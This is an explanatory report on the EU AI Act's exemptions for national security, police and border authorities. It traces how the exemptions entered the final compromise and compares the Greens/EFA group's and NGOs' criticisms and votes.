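# Greens/EFA criticism of the national security, migration and border exemptions in the EU AI Act

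## What the AI Act exempts for security, police and border authorities

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The rules apply to public authorities as well as companies, but they exempt national security work entirely and are less strict for police, migration and border authorities than for most other public bodies. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament objected to parts of this arrangement. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now also objected, but they described the problems differently and reached a different verdict on the final law.

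Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, including building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, and authorities may use them, but only with risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale or first use that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product such as a medical device, while police and border systems are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes education, hiring and asylum. The Act requires disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other applications, and imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters. It calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market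 the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws like the AI Act. The elected Parliament and the Council of member states' governments then amend the draft until both accept one text. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the chronology from European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 in trilogue, the closed talks between the three institutions. The Parliament endorsed the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

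Greens/EFA (Verts/ALE in French) is a political group in the European Parliament that combines Green parties with the regionalist parties of the European Free Alliance. From 2019 to 2024 it also included four members of Pirate parties, which campaign on digital rights. With roughly 70 of 705 seats, it could bargain over laws but not block them. A group that doesn't have the lead role on a law appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf. Greens/EFA had two for the AI Act, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, because two committees shared the file.

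The AI Omnibus has since amended the law. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports Parliament's final vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the main security, police and border exemptions. However, it changed the dates from which several of them matter and cut back part of the register of AI systems, so accounts from before the summer of 2026 are often wrong about both.

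The Act's exemptions are of three kinds, which differ widely in strength. An exclusion, such as the one for national security, puts a use entirely outside the Act, so even the Act's bans do not apply. An exception permits a particular use of a practice that the Act otherwise bans, such as police use of live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child. A derogation keeps a system under the Act but relaxes or waives one of the Act's duties.

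Some of what critics object to is not an exemption. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so a border force may use it as a high-risk system. This is better described as a gap in the ban, although *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, lists it among the Act's exemptions.

### National security

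Under the opening sentence of Article 2(3), the Act does not cover areas outside EU law or the member states' competences over national security. The practical exemption is in the next subparagraph, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. It excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved.

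The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company markets one product to both an army and a city police force, the product does not qualify for it, and under recital 24 the company must make the product comply with the Act. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. The recital's opening, as it appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, omits "exclusively", but the article includes the word and takes precedence.

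"In so far" means that the exclusion depends on how a system is used. The same software can be outside the Act when a security service uses it to hunt a foreign spy, but inside when detectives use it to look for a burglar. Under Recital 24, even temporary use for policing brings a system under the Act, and whoever uses it that way must ensure that it complies. Conversely, a system sold for policing falls outside the Act while someone uses it for national security, "with or without modification".

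Because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", it can cover a private contractor or a police unit doing national security work. By the same logic, an intelligence service has no blanket exemption, since the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers, is slightly wrong to describe the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for purposes such as national security. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a commercial face-matching product that was not designed for intelligence agencies is outside the Act while they use it solely for national security.

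The Act does not define national security or set out a procedure for claiming the exclusion. An authority that relies on it does not have to notify a regulator or register anything, so a mistaken or opportunistic claim may never be discovered. The Act does cover public security, which is ordinary police work, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* stresses that public and national security are hard to separate in practice. This difficulty is relevant to whether the exclusion fits EU case law.

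### Migration and borders

Migration and border control have no exclusion. Point 7 of Annex III, which Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* gives in full, makes four uses by public authorities high-risk:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing the risk (to security or health, or of irregular migration) that a person poses who intends to enter a member state or has entered it;
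- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including how reliable the evidence is;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents.

Point 7 covers these uses only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, so an authority that wants to use a lie detector still needs a legal basis in one of those laws.

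All four entries concern individuals. Software that forecasts how many people will reach a stretch of coast next month is therefore not on the list, even if a government uses the forecast to decide where to send patrols. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not on the list either, because point 7 excludes the verification of travel documents and point 1, on biometrics, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

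Under Article 6(3), a provider may also conclude that a system is not high-risk, even though Annex III covers its use, because it does not materially influence a decision. Recital 53's examples include detecting duplicates among a large number of applications and translating initial documents, both of which fit the work of an asylum office fairly well. The translation example is troubling because a mistranslated statement can damage an asylum claim. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, but it must document the assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

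Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, meaning the identification of people at a distance as they pass a camera, in publicly accessible spaces. Whether the ban covers live facial recognition at the border depends on how the Act defines those spaces. Police may still use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. These uses require a national law that allows them and an authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which police may request up to 24 hours after they start in urgent cases.

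Under recital 19, border control areas do not count as publicly accessible spaces, although other parts of the same airport can. A border force that runs live matching at a checkpoint therefore falls outside the ban and needs none of its exceptions, but the system is still high-risk. Only the recital excludes these areas. The definition in Article 3 depends on whether an undetermined number of people can enter a place, which is arguably true of a passport queue. However, the ban covers only law enforcement purposes, so live matching purely for migration control would fall outside it even without the recital.

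### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the start of most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, except for two on sexual imagery that the Omnibus added. None of the transitional rules below suspends the bans.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Registration (Article 49) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) fall outside those sections, so they still formally apply from August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so on the natural reading they have nothing to apply to before then.

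Under Article 111(2), a system placed on the market before the duties start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus kept that deadline but moved the cut-off for counting as an existing system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Police forces therefore have sixteen more months to acquire systems that can remain exempt until August 2030.

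Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the grace period further by applying it to the type and model rather than to each unit. If a company lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards on the same terms. A copy that a border agency buys in 2029 is therefore covered if the company lawfully sold one to another customer in 2027.

The EU's large databases have their own rule. Annex X lists them:

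- the Schengen Information System, with alerts on wanted and missing people;
- the Visa Information System (VIS);
- Eurodac, with the biometric data of asylum seekers;
- the Entry/Exit System, which logs border crossings;
- ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers before they leave home;
- ECRIS-TCN, on the criminal convictions of non-EU nationals;
- the framework that links them all.

AI components of these databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Some sources give the year as 2031, but the consolidated text after the Omnibus, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, confirms 2030.

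Statewatch says the databases have "a total exemption from the law until 2030", which slightly overstates it. The Article 5 bans apply to them throughout, and Article 111(1) obliges the EU to take the Act's requirements into account whenever it evaluates one of them. Still, ETIAS profiles millions of travellers who have no other way to visit, and the high-risk duties will not apply to its existing AI components for another four years.

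### Lighter duties for police and border authorities

Providers of most Annex III systems, and the public authorities that use them, must enter them in an EU database that is largely open to the public. Article 49(4) makes a derogation for biometric, police and migration systems. Their entries go into a secure non-public section, and they are shorter. The European Commission's *Article 49* has the field numbers and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* their meaning. Put together, they give this:

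| Who registers | What the closed entry holds | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, market status, member states | The data the system uses and its operating logic, any certificate, the declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| Provider that considers its system not high-risk | Contact details, trade name, intended purpose, market status | The Article 6(3) condition on which the provider relies |
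| Authority that uses the system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |

Only the Commission and certain national supervisors may access the non-public section of the EU database, which lists high-risk AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. These supervisors are data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. Police forces must separately notify them of the results of fundamental rights assessments. The Act gives asylum lawyers and journalists no similar way to obtain those results.

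For systems that a provider considers not high-risk, the Omnibus deleted the fields that summarised the provider's grounds and listed the member states. The closed section never held the grounds, so it loses only the list of member states, though Article 49(4) still refers to that field. Under the original text, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could request documents directly. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

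To guard against mistaken identity, Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption must have a basis in law, so police cannot waive the second check on their own authority. It removes only that check, and the Act's general requirement of human oversight still applies.

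Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a high-risk system to be used before its conformity assessment is complete, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security. Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without that permission if there is an urgent public security reason or an imminent threat to life, but they must request it during or after the use, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. It is unclear what would happen to an arrest already made using those results. The market surveillance authority reports the permissions it grants to the Commission and the other member states, but leaves out sensitive operational data, meaning details of criminal-justice operations whose disclosure could harm proceedings.

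The remaining exemptions limit what people must be told. Article 50 requires notice when someone talks to a chatbot or when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. Subject to safeguards, this duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, but people who report offences through a chatbot must still be told that it is one. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. For law enforcement, the EU's police data protection directive applies instead, and under it national law can allow police to delay or withhold the information.

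Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The article has no clause about police or borders, but the right does not apply where EU or national law restricts it, so its scope will depend on 27 national legislatures.

### One face-matching system, three buyers

Suppose a company develops software that compares faces in camera footage with a gallery of photographs. It first puts the software on the market in January 2028, after the duties have started, and sells it to an intelligence service that will use it only for counter-espionage, a police force, and a border agency that wants to identify people without papers.

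| | Intelligence service | Police force | Border agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the use | Outside the Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Live matching | No limit in the Act | Banned in public places, with exceptions | Outside the ban in border control areas |
| Registration | None | Closed section | Closed section |
| Two people confirm a match | No | Yes, unless a law waives it | Yes, unless a law waives it |
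| Use before conformity assessment | No limit in the Act | With permission; in an emergency, permission can follow | With prior permission |
| Telling the person | No | Under the police data protection directive | Yes, if the system helps decide about them |
| Explanation on request | No | Yes, unless a law restricts it | Yes, unless a law restricts it |

The company must meet all of the Act's obligations for providers because it sells the product for policing as well as espionage. The intelligence service therefore receives software that complies with the Act, but its own use of that software is exempt. If the company had built a separate version only for the service, that version would also be exempt.

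To search recorded footage for a particular suspect, the police force needs authorisation from a court or a comparable authority within 48 hours, except when it is making a first identification from objective facts about the offence. It must also report its use of such searches every year, leaving out sensitive operational data. The border agency is mostly free of these duties because they apply to criminal investigations, so they do not protect someone the agency is trying to identify for deportation. The border agency does have a stricter duty to notify the person when it is doing migration control. If its officers investigate smugglers, they act as law enforcement and the rules for police apply.

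If the software were instead first sold in November 2027, neither the police force nor the border agency would have to comply with the high-risk rules before 2 August 2030, unless the software's design changed significantly. If the software had gone into the Entry/Exit System before August 2027, the deadline would be 31 December 2030.

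## How the exemptions entered the final compromise

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, excluded military systems but not national security. The member states' governments added an exclusion for national security seven months later. They accepted weaker wording in negotiations with Parliament in late 2023, but the full exclusion had returned by early 2024. The closed section of the EU database was a compromise, because the governments had wanted to exempt police and border authorities from registration entirely.

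Most of the evidence comes from papers by the Council's presidency, which passes to a different government every six months. The longest is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November 2023 that sets the institutions' texts side by side. The Council's other papers on the Act have the same title, so only their dates distinguish them. Together with a text that leaked from the final talks, they give this sequence:

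| Text | National security | Migration and border uses on the high-risk list | Registration of police and border systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | Not mentioned; only military systems are outside the law | Polygraphs and emotion detection, risk assessment, checks on travel documents, help with applications | Public database |
| Council, December 2022 | Outside the law, with military and defence | Drops checks on travel documents | None |
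| Parliament, June 2023 | No change to the Commission's text | Adds identifying people and forecasting migration; bans emotion recognition at borders | Public database |
| Trilogue text, December 2023 | Reserved to member states; only military and defence systems are outside the law | Includes identification but not forecasting; document checks still in dispute | Closed section |
| Final Act, 2024 | Outside the law, if that is the exclusive purpose | Polygraphs, risk assessment, help with applications, identification | Closed section |

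### The first drafts

Article 2(3) of the Commission's proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". But the Commission separately proposed to leave AI components of the EU's large police and migration databases outside the Act indefinitely if they entered service within a year of the Act's start date, unless new legislation on the databases significantly changed those components. The 2030 deadline that Statewatch criticises is therefore stricter than the Commission's proposal.

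Interior and justice ministers discussed the draft informally in July 2021. In September, officials held a workshop on how it would affect their field, including the costs and whether products would still be available. Eighteen governments then sent written comments, according to the Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November 2021.

A week later, the Slovenian presidency circulated the Council of the EU's first compromise text, dated 29 November 2021. It excluded systems developed or used "exclusively for military or national security purposes". The presidency justified the addition by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The draft also removed crime analytics from the high-risk list. This software searches large datasets for hidden patterns about people.

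### France, the other governments and the police

The Council's position, adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, went further. It excluded AI systems insofar as anyone sold or used them for activities "concerning military, defence or national security, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The Council had dropped the word "exclusively", so a product sold to both an intelligence service and a police force could have been partly outside the Act. The governments had already used an almost identical clause in their 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on electronic communications, according to Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar writing for Verfassungsblog.

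The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* that the exemptions reflected the wishes of "a number of Member States". Journalists at Investigate Europe later identified some of these states from more than 100 documents on meetings of Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, quote the French representative on 18 November 2022: "The exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs." At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France.

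The minutes are good evidence of what France wanted and who agreed, but weaker evidence that France caused the exclusion, because the Council's draft already excluded national security a year before the French representative spoke. The word "maintained" also fits a government defending an existing text. France may well have pushed for the exclusion earlier, perhaps in the written comments of 2021, but the quoted minutes do not show this. The Council's vote was unanimous, so no government objected to the exclusion strongly enough to oppose the whole package.

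Police forces also lobbied, and in May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for specific exemptions. Statewatch documents a less visible effort by the European Clearing Board, whose AI group worked to weaken the Act's safeguards. Senior police officers from the member states set up the board, an informal group that connects national forces to the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the AI group's work "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The document lists changes to the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, the use of fingerprints and the duty to publish which AI systems police use or develop.

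Lobbyists have an interest in overstating their success, so the document does not prove that the board changed the text. But the timing is consistent with the board's claim about publication. The Slovenian draft did not change the article on registration, while the Council's position a year later exempted police and border authorities from it. The board's list of successes does not include national security or the treatment of migration systems.

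### Parliament's mandate and the search for a compromise

Parliament did not amend Article 2(3) in June 2023, so its negotiators entered the talks with the Commission's exclusion, which covered only military AI. They also wanted the AI in the EU's large databases to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force, which would have meant August 2028. Later they insisted that a judge should authorise any use, for public security reasons, of a system that had not yet undergone its conformity assessment.

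In a Council of the EU note of 25 September 2023, the Spanish presidency asked the other governments whether they could move towards Parliament's position by borrowing the wording on national security from the Data Act, a recent EU law on access to data. Talks on 2 and 3 October ended without agreement. The presidency set out two options in a note of 17 October. The first would have made the AI Act "without prejudice" to the member states' powers over defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second would have kept the full exclusion for defence but used softer wording for national security.

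An exclusion takes a system out of the Act. The softer wording, a reservation of powers, would only have meant that the Act did not reduce what governments may do to protect national security, so a company that sold software only to an intelligence service could arguably still have had to test and document it as the Act requires.

On 24 November the presidency chose the second option, because Parliament "appears to have no flexibility" on the Council's wording. The presidency's draft reserved "public security or national security" to the member states. Public security includes ordinary police work, so this wording could have cast doubt on much of what the Act requires of police. By the final talks in December, the negotiating text mentioned only national security.

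The October note also set out two ways to soften the Council's demand that police and border authorities be exempt from registration. The authorities could enter limited information in the public database or register in a part of it that the public cannot see. The presidency proposed the second option to the governments in November.

### The reasons that governments gave

The governments relied mainly on the treaty to justify the national security exclusion. The Spanish presidency added that it was "imperative to spell out this exception" because doubts might persist about what national security covers. The final Act does not define the term, so those doubts remain.

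The presidency defended the police exemptions by saying that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". This does not explain why a list of their systems should be secret, and the presidency gave no separate reason for the closed section, though it said that registration, even in that form, would help protect fundamental rights against misuse. It wanted a deadline for the large databases late enough "not to jeopardise their operation", and settled on the end of 2030.

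In its October note, the presidency judged each migration use by its effect on individuals. It recommended accepting Parliament's entry on identifying people because such systems could affect their rights. It rejected the entry on forecasting because the impact "appears to be negligible", but did not address how governments might act on a forecast. It supported dropping the entry on checking travel documents because the software was improving and only tests whether a document is genuine.

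The documents that Investigate Europe obtained also contain arguments from national governments. In a note of 24 November 2023, France wanted police to be able to search for a person "expressing a religious belief or political opinion", for example by wearing a badge, if the person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The presidency's October paper had already proposed allowing police to sort people by such traits where there was a direct link to a specific crime or threat, so France was again defending an existing proposal. France also argued on 15 November that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use of the technologies.

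Greece made a more specific demand in late November, when its ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" for prisons and border zones from any ban on real-time biometric identification. Recital 19 of the final Act says that border control areas are not publicly accessible spaces, which largely gives Greece what it wanted at the border. The equivalent recital in the 2021 Slovenian draft did not mention borders, so this point was added later. The minutes record Greece's request but do not show that it led to the addition.

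Maggiore and colleagues quote Spain's ambassador as calling predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement" in October 2023, and note that Spain already uses such software. The presidency's paper from that month contains almost the same sentence. The match supports the accuracy of the minutes, but it also suggests that the ambassador, who represented the presidency at the time, may have been presenting its paper rather than lobbying for Spain.

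### The text on the table in December 2023

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators spent the last day on the bans and national security, and titled that part of its report "Victory for the EU Council on security issues".

The German news site netzpolitik.org published a text that the Council had presented during these talks. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* reproduces it with labels showing the status of many provisions. His German version, *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, contains the full text of the registration article.

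| Provision | Label | In the final Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment of people who enter a member state | "draft agreement" | Yes |
| Help with asylum, visa and residence applications | "draft agreement" | Yes |
| Identifying people in migration and border control | "Text Commission based on Parliament proposal" | Yes |
| Checks on travel documents | "Council proposes deletion" | No |
| Crime analytics by police | "Council proposal to delete" | No |
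| Waiver of the rule that two people confirm a biometric match | "Draft agreement" | Yes |
| Duty of public authorities to register | "Commission compromise based on Council and EP requests" | Yes |
| Registration article, including the closed section | "Commission compromise proposal" | Yes |

The labels show how far the negotiators had got, but they do not reliably show who wanted what. "Draft agreement" means that both sides had provisionally accepted a provision, whoever proposed it. The waiver of the two-person check has that label, although the presidency's November note lists it among the police exceptions that the Council wanted to keep. The Commission may have drafted the compromise on registration, but the Council had offered a closed section seven weeks earlier, in its October note. The closed section was therefore a concession by governments that had wanted no registration at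 all, though it was still a loss for anyone who wanted a public register.

Article 2 has no label in the leaked text. It reserves national security to the member states and excludes outright only systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes", restoring the word "exclusively".

The negotiators later changed the leaked text, although it is headed "final deal". It lists 19 offences for which police could use live facial recognition to find suspects, while the final Act lists 16. It also gives police 48 hours to request authorisation in urgent cases, compared with 24 in the final Act. The leak is reliable evidence of what the Council proposed, but not of what Parliament accepted.

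Parliament was also divided. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache and the Social Democrats' group leader, Iratxe García Pérez, seem to have supported the Council's demands for a time, while Brando Benifei, the Social Democrats' chief negotiator, opposed them. Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans. Henning does not say what the Greens/EFA negotiators argued during the negotiations.

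Accounts from anonymous participants fill some of this gap but are hard to check. One source in Parliament told Investigate Europe that the fight over national security "was one of the toughest and we lost it". This credibly describes how Parliament's side saw the result. Another unnamed official said the negotiators had "achieved that every product would be authorised by an independent national authority". The final Act does not require this for most high-risk systems, so the official was either speaking loosely or misremembering.

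According to the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024, the Council kept all its exceptions for police, but in return had to accept data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, as supervisors of police AI. Parliament gave up its demand that a judge approve the use of systems before their conformity assessment. In exchange, the Council restored the Commission's power, deleted by the governments in 2022, to review such approvals.

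### How national security returned to the exclusion

The Council's public summary of the December deal has the same structure as the leaked text. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reposted it as *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). According to the summary, the Act would not affect member states' competences in national security and would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Luca Bertuzzi, then Euractiv's technology editor, also described the main concession as an exemption for military and defence uses, which governments "led by France" had insisted on. But he referred to a "national security exemption" as well, so press accounts alone are not enough to establish what the negotiators had agreed.

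On 26 January 2024 Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, told the other governments that the compromise "makes it clear that national security is excluded". Belgium described the change to Article 2(3) as fine-tuning to bring the wording closer to the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The final article again lists national security alongside military and defence purposes.

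National security was therefore most likely put back into the outright exclusion between 9 December and 26 January, after the political deal. It is also possible that the negotiators agreed on this during the talks and that the Council's summary was imprecise. Vogiatzoglou dates the clause only to the "final stages" of the trilogue, which fits either explanation. If the change came in January, it was larger than "fine tuned" suggests, because it turned a reservation of powers into a full exclusion.

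The Belgian note also explains why recital 24 of the final Act lacks the word "exclusively" although the article includes it. The presidency wrote that the recital, then numbered 12a, had kept the Council's original wording. The recital still describes the broader exclusion that the governments wanted in 2022. The stated purpose of the January work was to align the recitals with the articles, but on national security the article's wording seems to have moved closer to the recital's.

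None of these documents identifies who asked for the change. In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, Agence Europe reported that countries led by France were still trying to influence parts of the text after Belgium circulated it. All 27 governments endorsed the text on 2 February, according to the law firm White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online*.

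## What Greens/EFA and the NGOs said, and how the group voted

When Parliament voted on the deal in March 2024, 58 of the 64 Greens/EFA members who took part supported it. The group regretted the weak limits on facial recognition but presented the rules on migration AI as a safeguard. Its Pirate members opposed the Act because of facial recognition. The NGOs condemned the exemptions for police and border authorities, and they, rather than the group, publicly attacked the national security exclusion.

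### Lagodinsky's amendments of 2022

The group's most far-reaching demands date from 2022, when Parliament's committees were amending the Commission's draft. *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*, from the parliamentary database Parltrack, lists 601 amendments under the name of the group's negotiator. It does not show who co-signed them, so they are better evidence of what he wanted than of what all the group's members had agreed. MEPs also tend to ask for more at this stage than they expect to get.

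In March 2022, Lagodinsky proposed in the legal affairs committee to narrow the exclusion for military AI to military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. In June, he proposed in the two lead committees to delete that exclusion. He also wanted to delete an exclusion for foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the EU. None of his amendments to Article 2 mentions national security, although the Council's draft already excluded it. This may be because committees amend the Commission's draft, which had no national security exclusion.

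On migration, he proposed to ban border and asylum authorities from using AI for:

- profiling people or assessing the risk they pose, except to identify needs for care and support;
- polygraphs and similar tools that claim to detect deception;
- remote biometric identification in migration management, border surveillance and humanitarian aid;
- predicting offences or "rule-breaking" by profiling individuals, groups or locations, which he wanted to ban for police too.

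A separate ban on emotion recognition would have applied in every field and spared only assistive technology for personal use.

Lagodinsky wanted public authorities to register all their AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and to publish an assessment of how each high-risk system affects fundamental rights. He proposed no exception for police or border forces. For AI in the EU's large migration databases, he proposed replacing the Commission's indefinite exclusion with a deadline one year after the Act's start date. He also proposed that only a judge could authorise the use of a system before its conformity assessment, much as Parliament later demanded in the trilogue.

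One amendment would have given everyone a right "not to be subject to a high-risk AI system". Taken literally, it would have let travellers refuse automated screening and suspects refuse police software, which no government was likely to accept. Elsewhere, he would have let police delay informing suspects during an ongoing investigation where EU law allows it, and withhold an explanation where this was necessary and proportionate for dealing with a specific offence.

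### The NGOs' demands and Parliament's position

Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* reproduces a December 2022 joint statement in which more than 160 organisations made similar demands. Access Now, EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) drafted the statement. The organisations called for bans on the risk profiling of migrants, on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and on remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities. Lagodinsky had already proposed all of these bans.

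In their statement, the NGOs went further than Lagodinsky's amendments on forecasting by calling for a ban on software that predicts irregular migration when authorities use the predictions to stop people from travelling. His proposed ban on predicting "rule-breaking" at particular locations might have covered some of this software, but it did not mention migration forecasts. The NGOs also wanted the high-risk list to include other forecasting tools, handheld fingerprint scanners, and border surveillance with drones or thermal cameras. They wanted the EU's databases to follow the same timetable as other systems, and they opposed any exemption from registration. The statement does not mention national security, although the Council adopted its national security exclusion that same month. Lagodinsky's amendments to Article 2 do not mention it either.

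Parliament's lead committees met some of these demands on 11 May 2023. In *European Parliament endorses protections against AI in migration*, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network welcomed the committees' ban on emotion recognition, including at borders, and their decision to treat forecasting, border surveillance and handheld biometric scanners as high-risk. But the committees had not banned all risk profiling of migrants, or forecasts that help authorities push people back across a border.

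The network said it had collected 38 testimonies, concerning 1,076 people, in which a drone appeared before an illegal pushback. It said rescuers should use drones to find people in danger, and it did not want them banned. On drones, the NGOs were asking for the kind of regulation that the high-risk category provides.

The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Greens/EFA announced in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". Lagodinsky called the bans "a big win for our group" and said that none of them had been in the Commission's proposal.

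Both claims need qualifying. The Commission had already proposed to ban live facial recognition by police, though with broad exceptions that Parliament removed. On the same day, Parliament rejected a ban on automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). Lagodinsky had proposed such a ban a year earlier. Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the group, still called the result on facial recognition "a historic success for the civil rights movement".

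The group's press release did not mention migration. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, was more reserved. Speaking for the organisation in *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, Aszódi praised Parliament for strengthening fundamental rights but regretted that it had not done more for some of the people who most needed protection.

### The group's welcome in March 2024

Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed the final Act on 13 March as a "historic step towards ethical AI governance". Lagodinsky credited the group with helping to ban emotion recognition for students and employees and some forms of predictive policing. He conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust". He said AI for migration purposes counted as high-risk and was therefore "subject to certain obligations".

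His remark about migration is a roughly accurate summary of the law but weak as a claim of success. The Commission's first draft had already classed risk assessment, polygraphs and help with asylum applications as high-risk, and Lagodinsky had tried to ban the first two. Parliament added the identification of people in migration control to the high-risk list, but he had also wanted to ban remote biometric identification there.

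Van Sparrentak promised that people in Europe would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as parents had in the Dutch child benefits scandal, when the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud. She did not discuss police or borders. The promise is less secure for people who face police or border authorities, because national law can restrict their right to an explanation.

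Alexandra Geese, another Green member, was more critical of the governments in Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* (April 2024). She said the Council had watered down the list of bans "in the final stages and even after the final trilogue". She still defended the Act, because without it "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable". That is one reason a member who disliked the security provisions might vote for the whole law.

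None of these statements contains an objection to the national security exclusion. Geese's complaint about changes after the trilogue fits the likely history of that clause, but she was talking about the bans. Green members may have objected in plenary speeches or in the closed negotiations, where Parliament's team as a whole resisted the Council's wording. Judging by the amendments, press releases and interview, though, the objection came from the NGOs, and accounts that attribute it to Greens/EFA need a separate source.

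### The Pirates and the roll call

The Pirates had broken with the rest of the group a month earlier, when the lead committees approved the deal. In Patrick Breyer's *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act*, Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, said that national governments had "managed to cripple" the law. Breyer argued that its exceptions for live facial recognition would undo the ban. He said police across Europe were looking for more than 6,000 people under arrest warrants for the offences listed in the Act, so governments could use those searches to justify permanent surveillance of any public space. He did not mention that the police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

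On the day of the final vote, European Pirates (2024) announced that the Pirate members would vote against the Act. Breyer called it an "instruction manual" for biometric mass surveillance. He listed "video lie detector" systems among the technologies it left open to governments, which was the closest either man came to discussing the rules on migration. Kolaja was pleased with the stricter rules he had negotiated for software that monitors students during online exams, but concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives". Neither mentioned the national security exclusion or the closed section of the EU database.

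HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a compilation of the official roll call, gives the result as 523 in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
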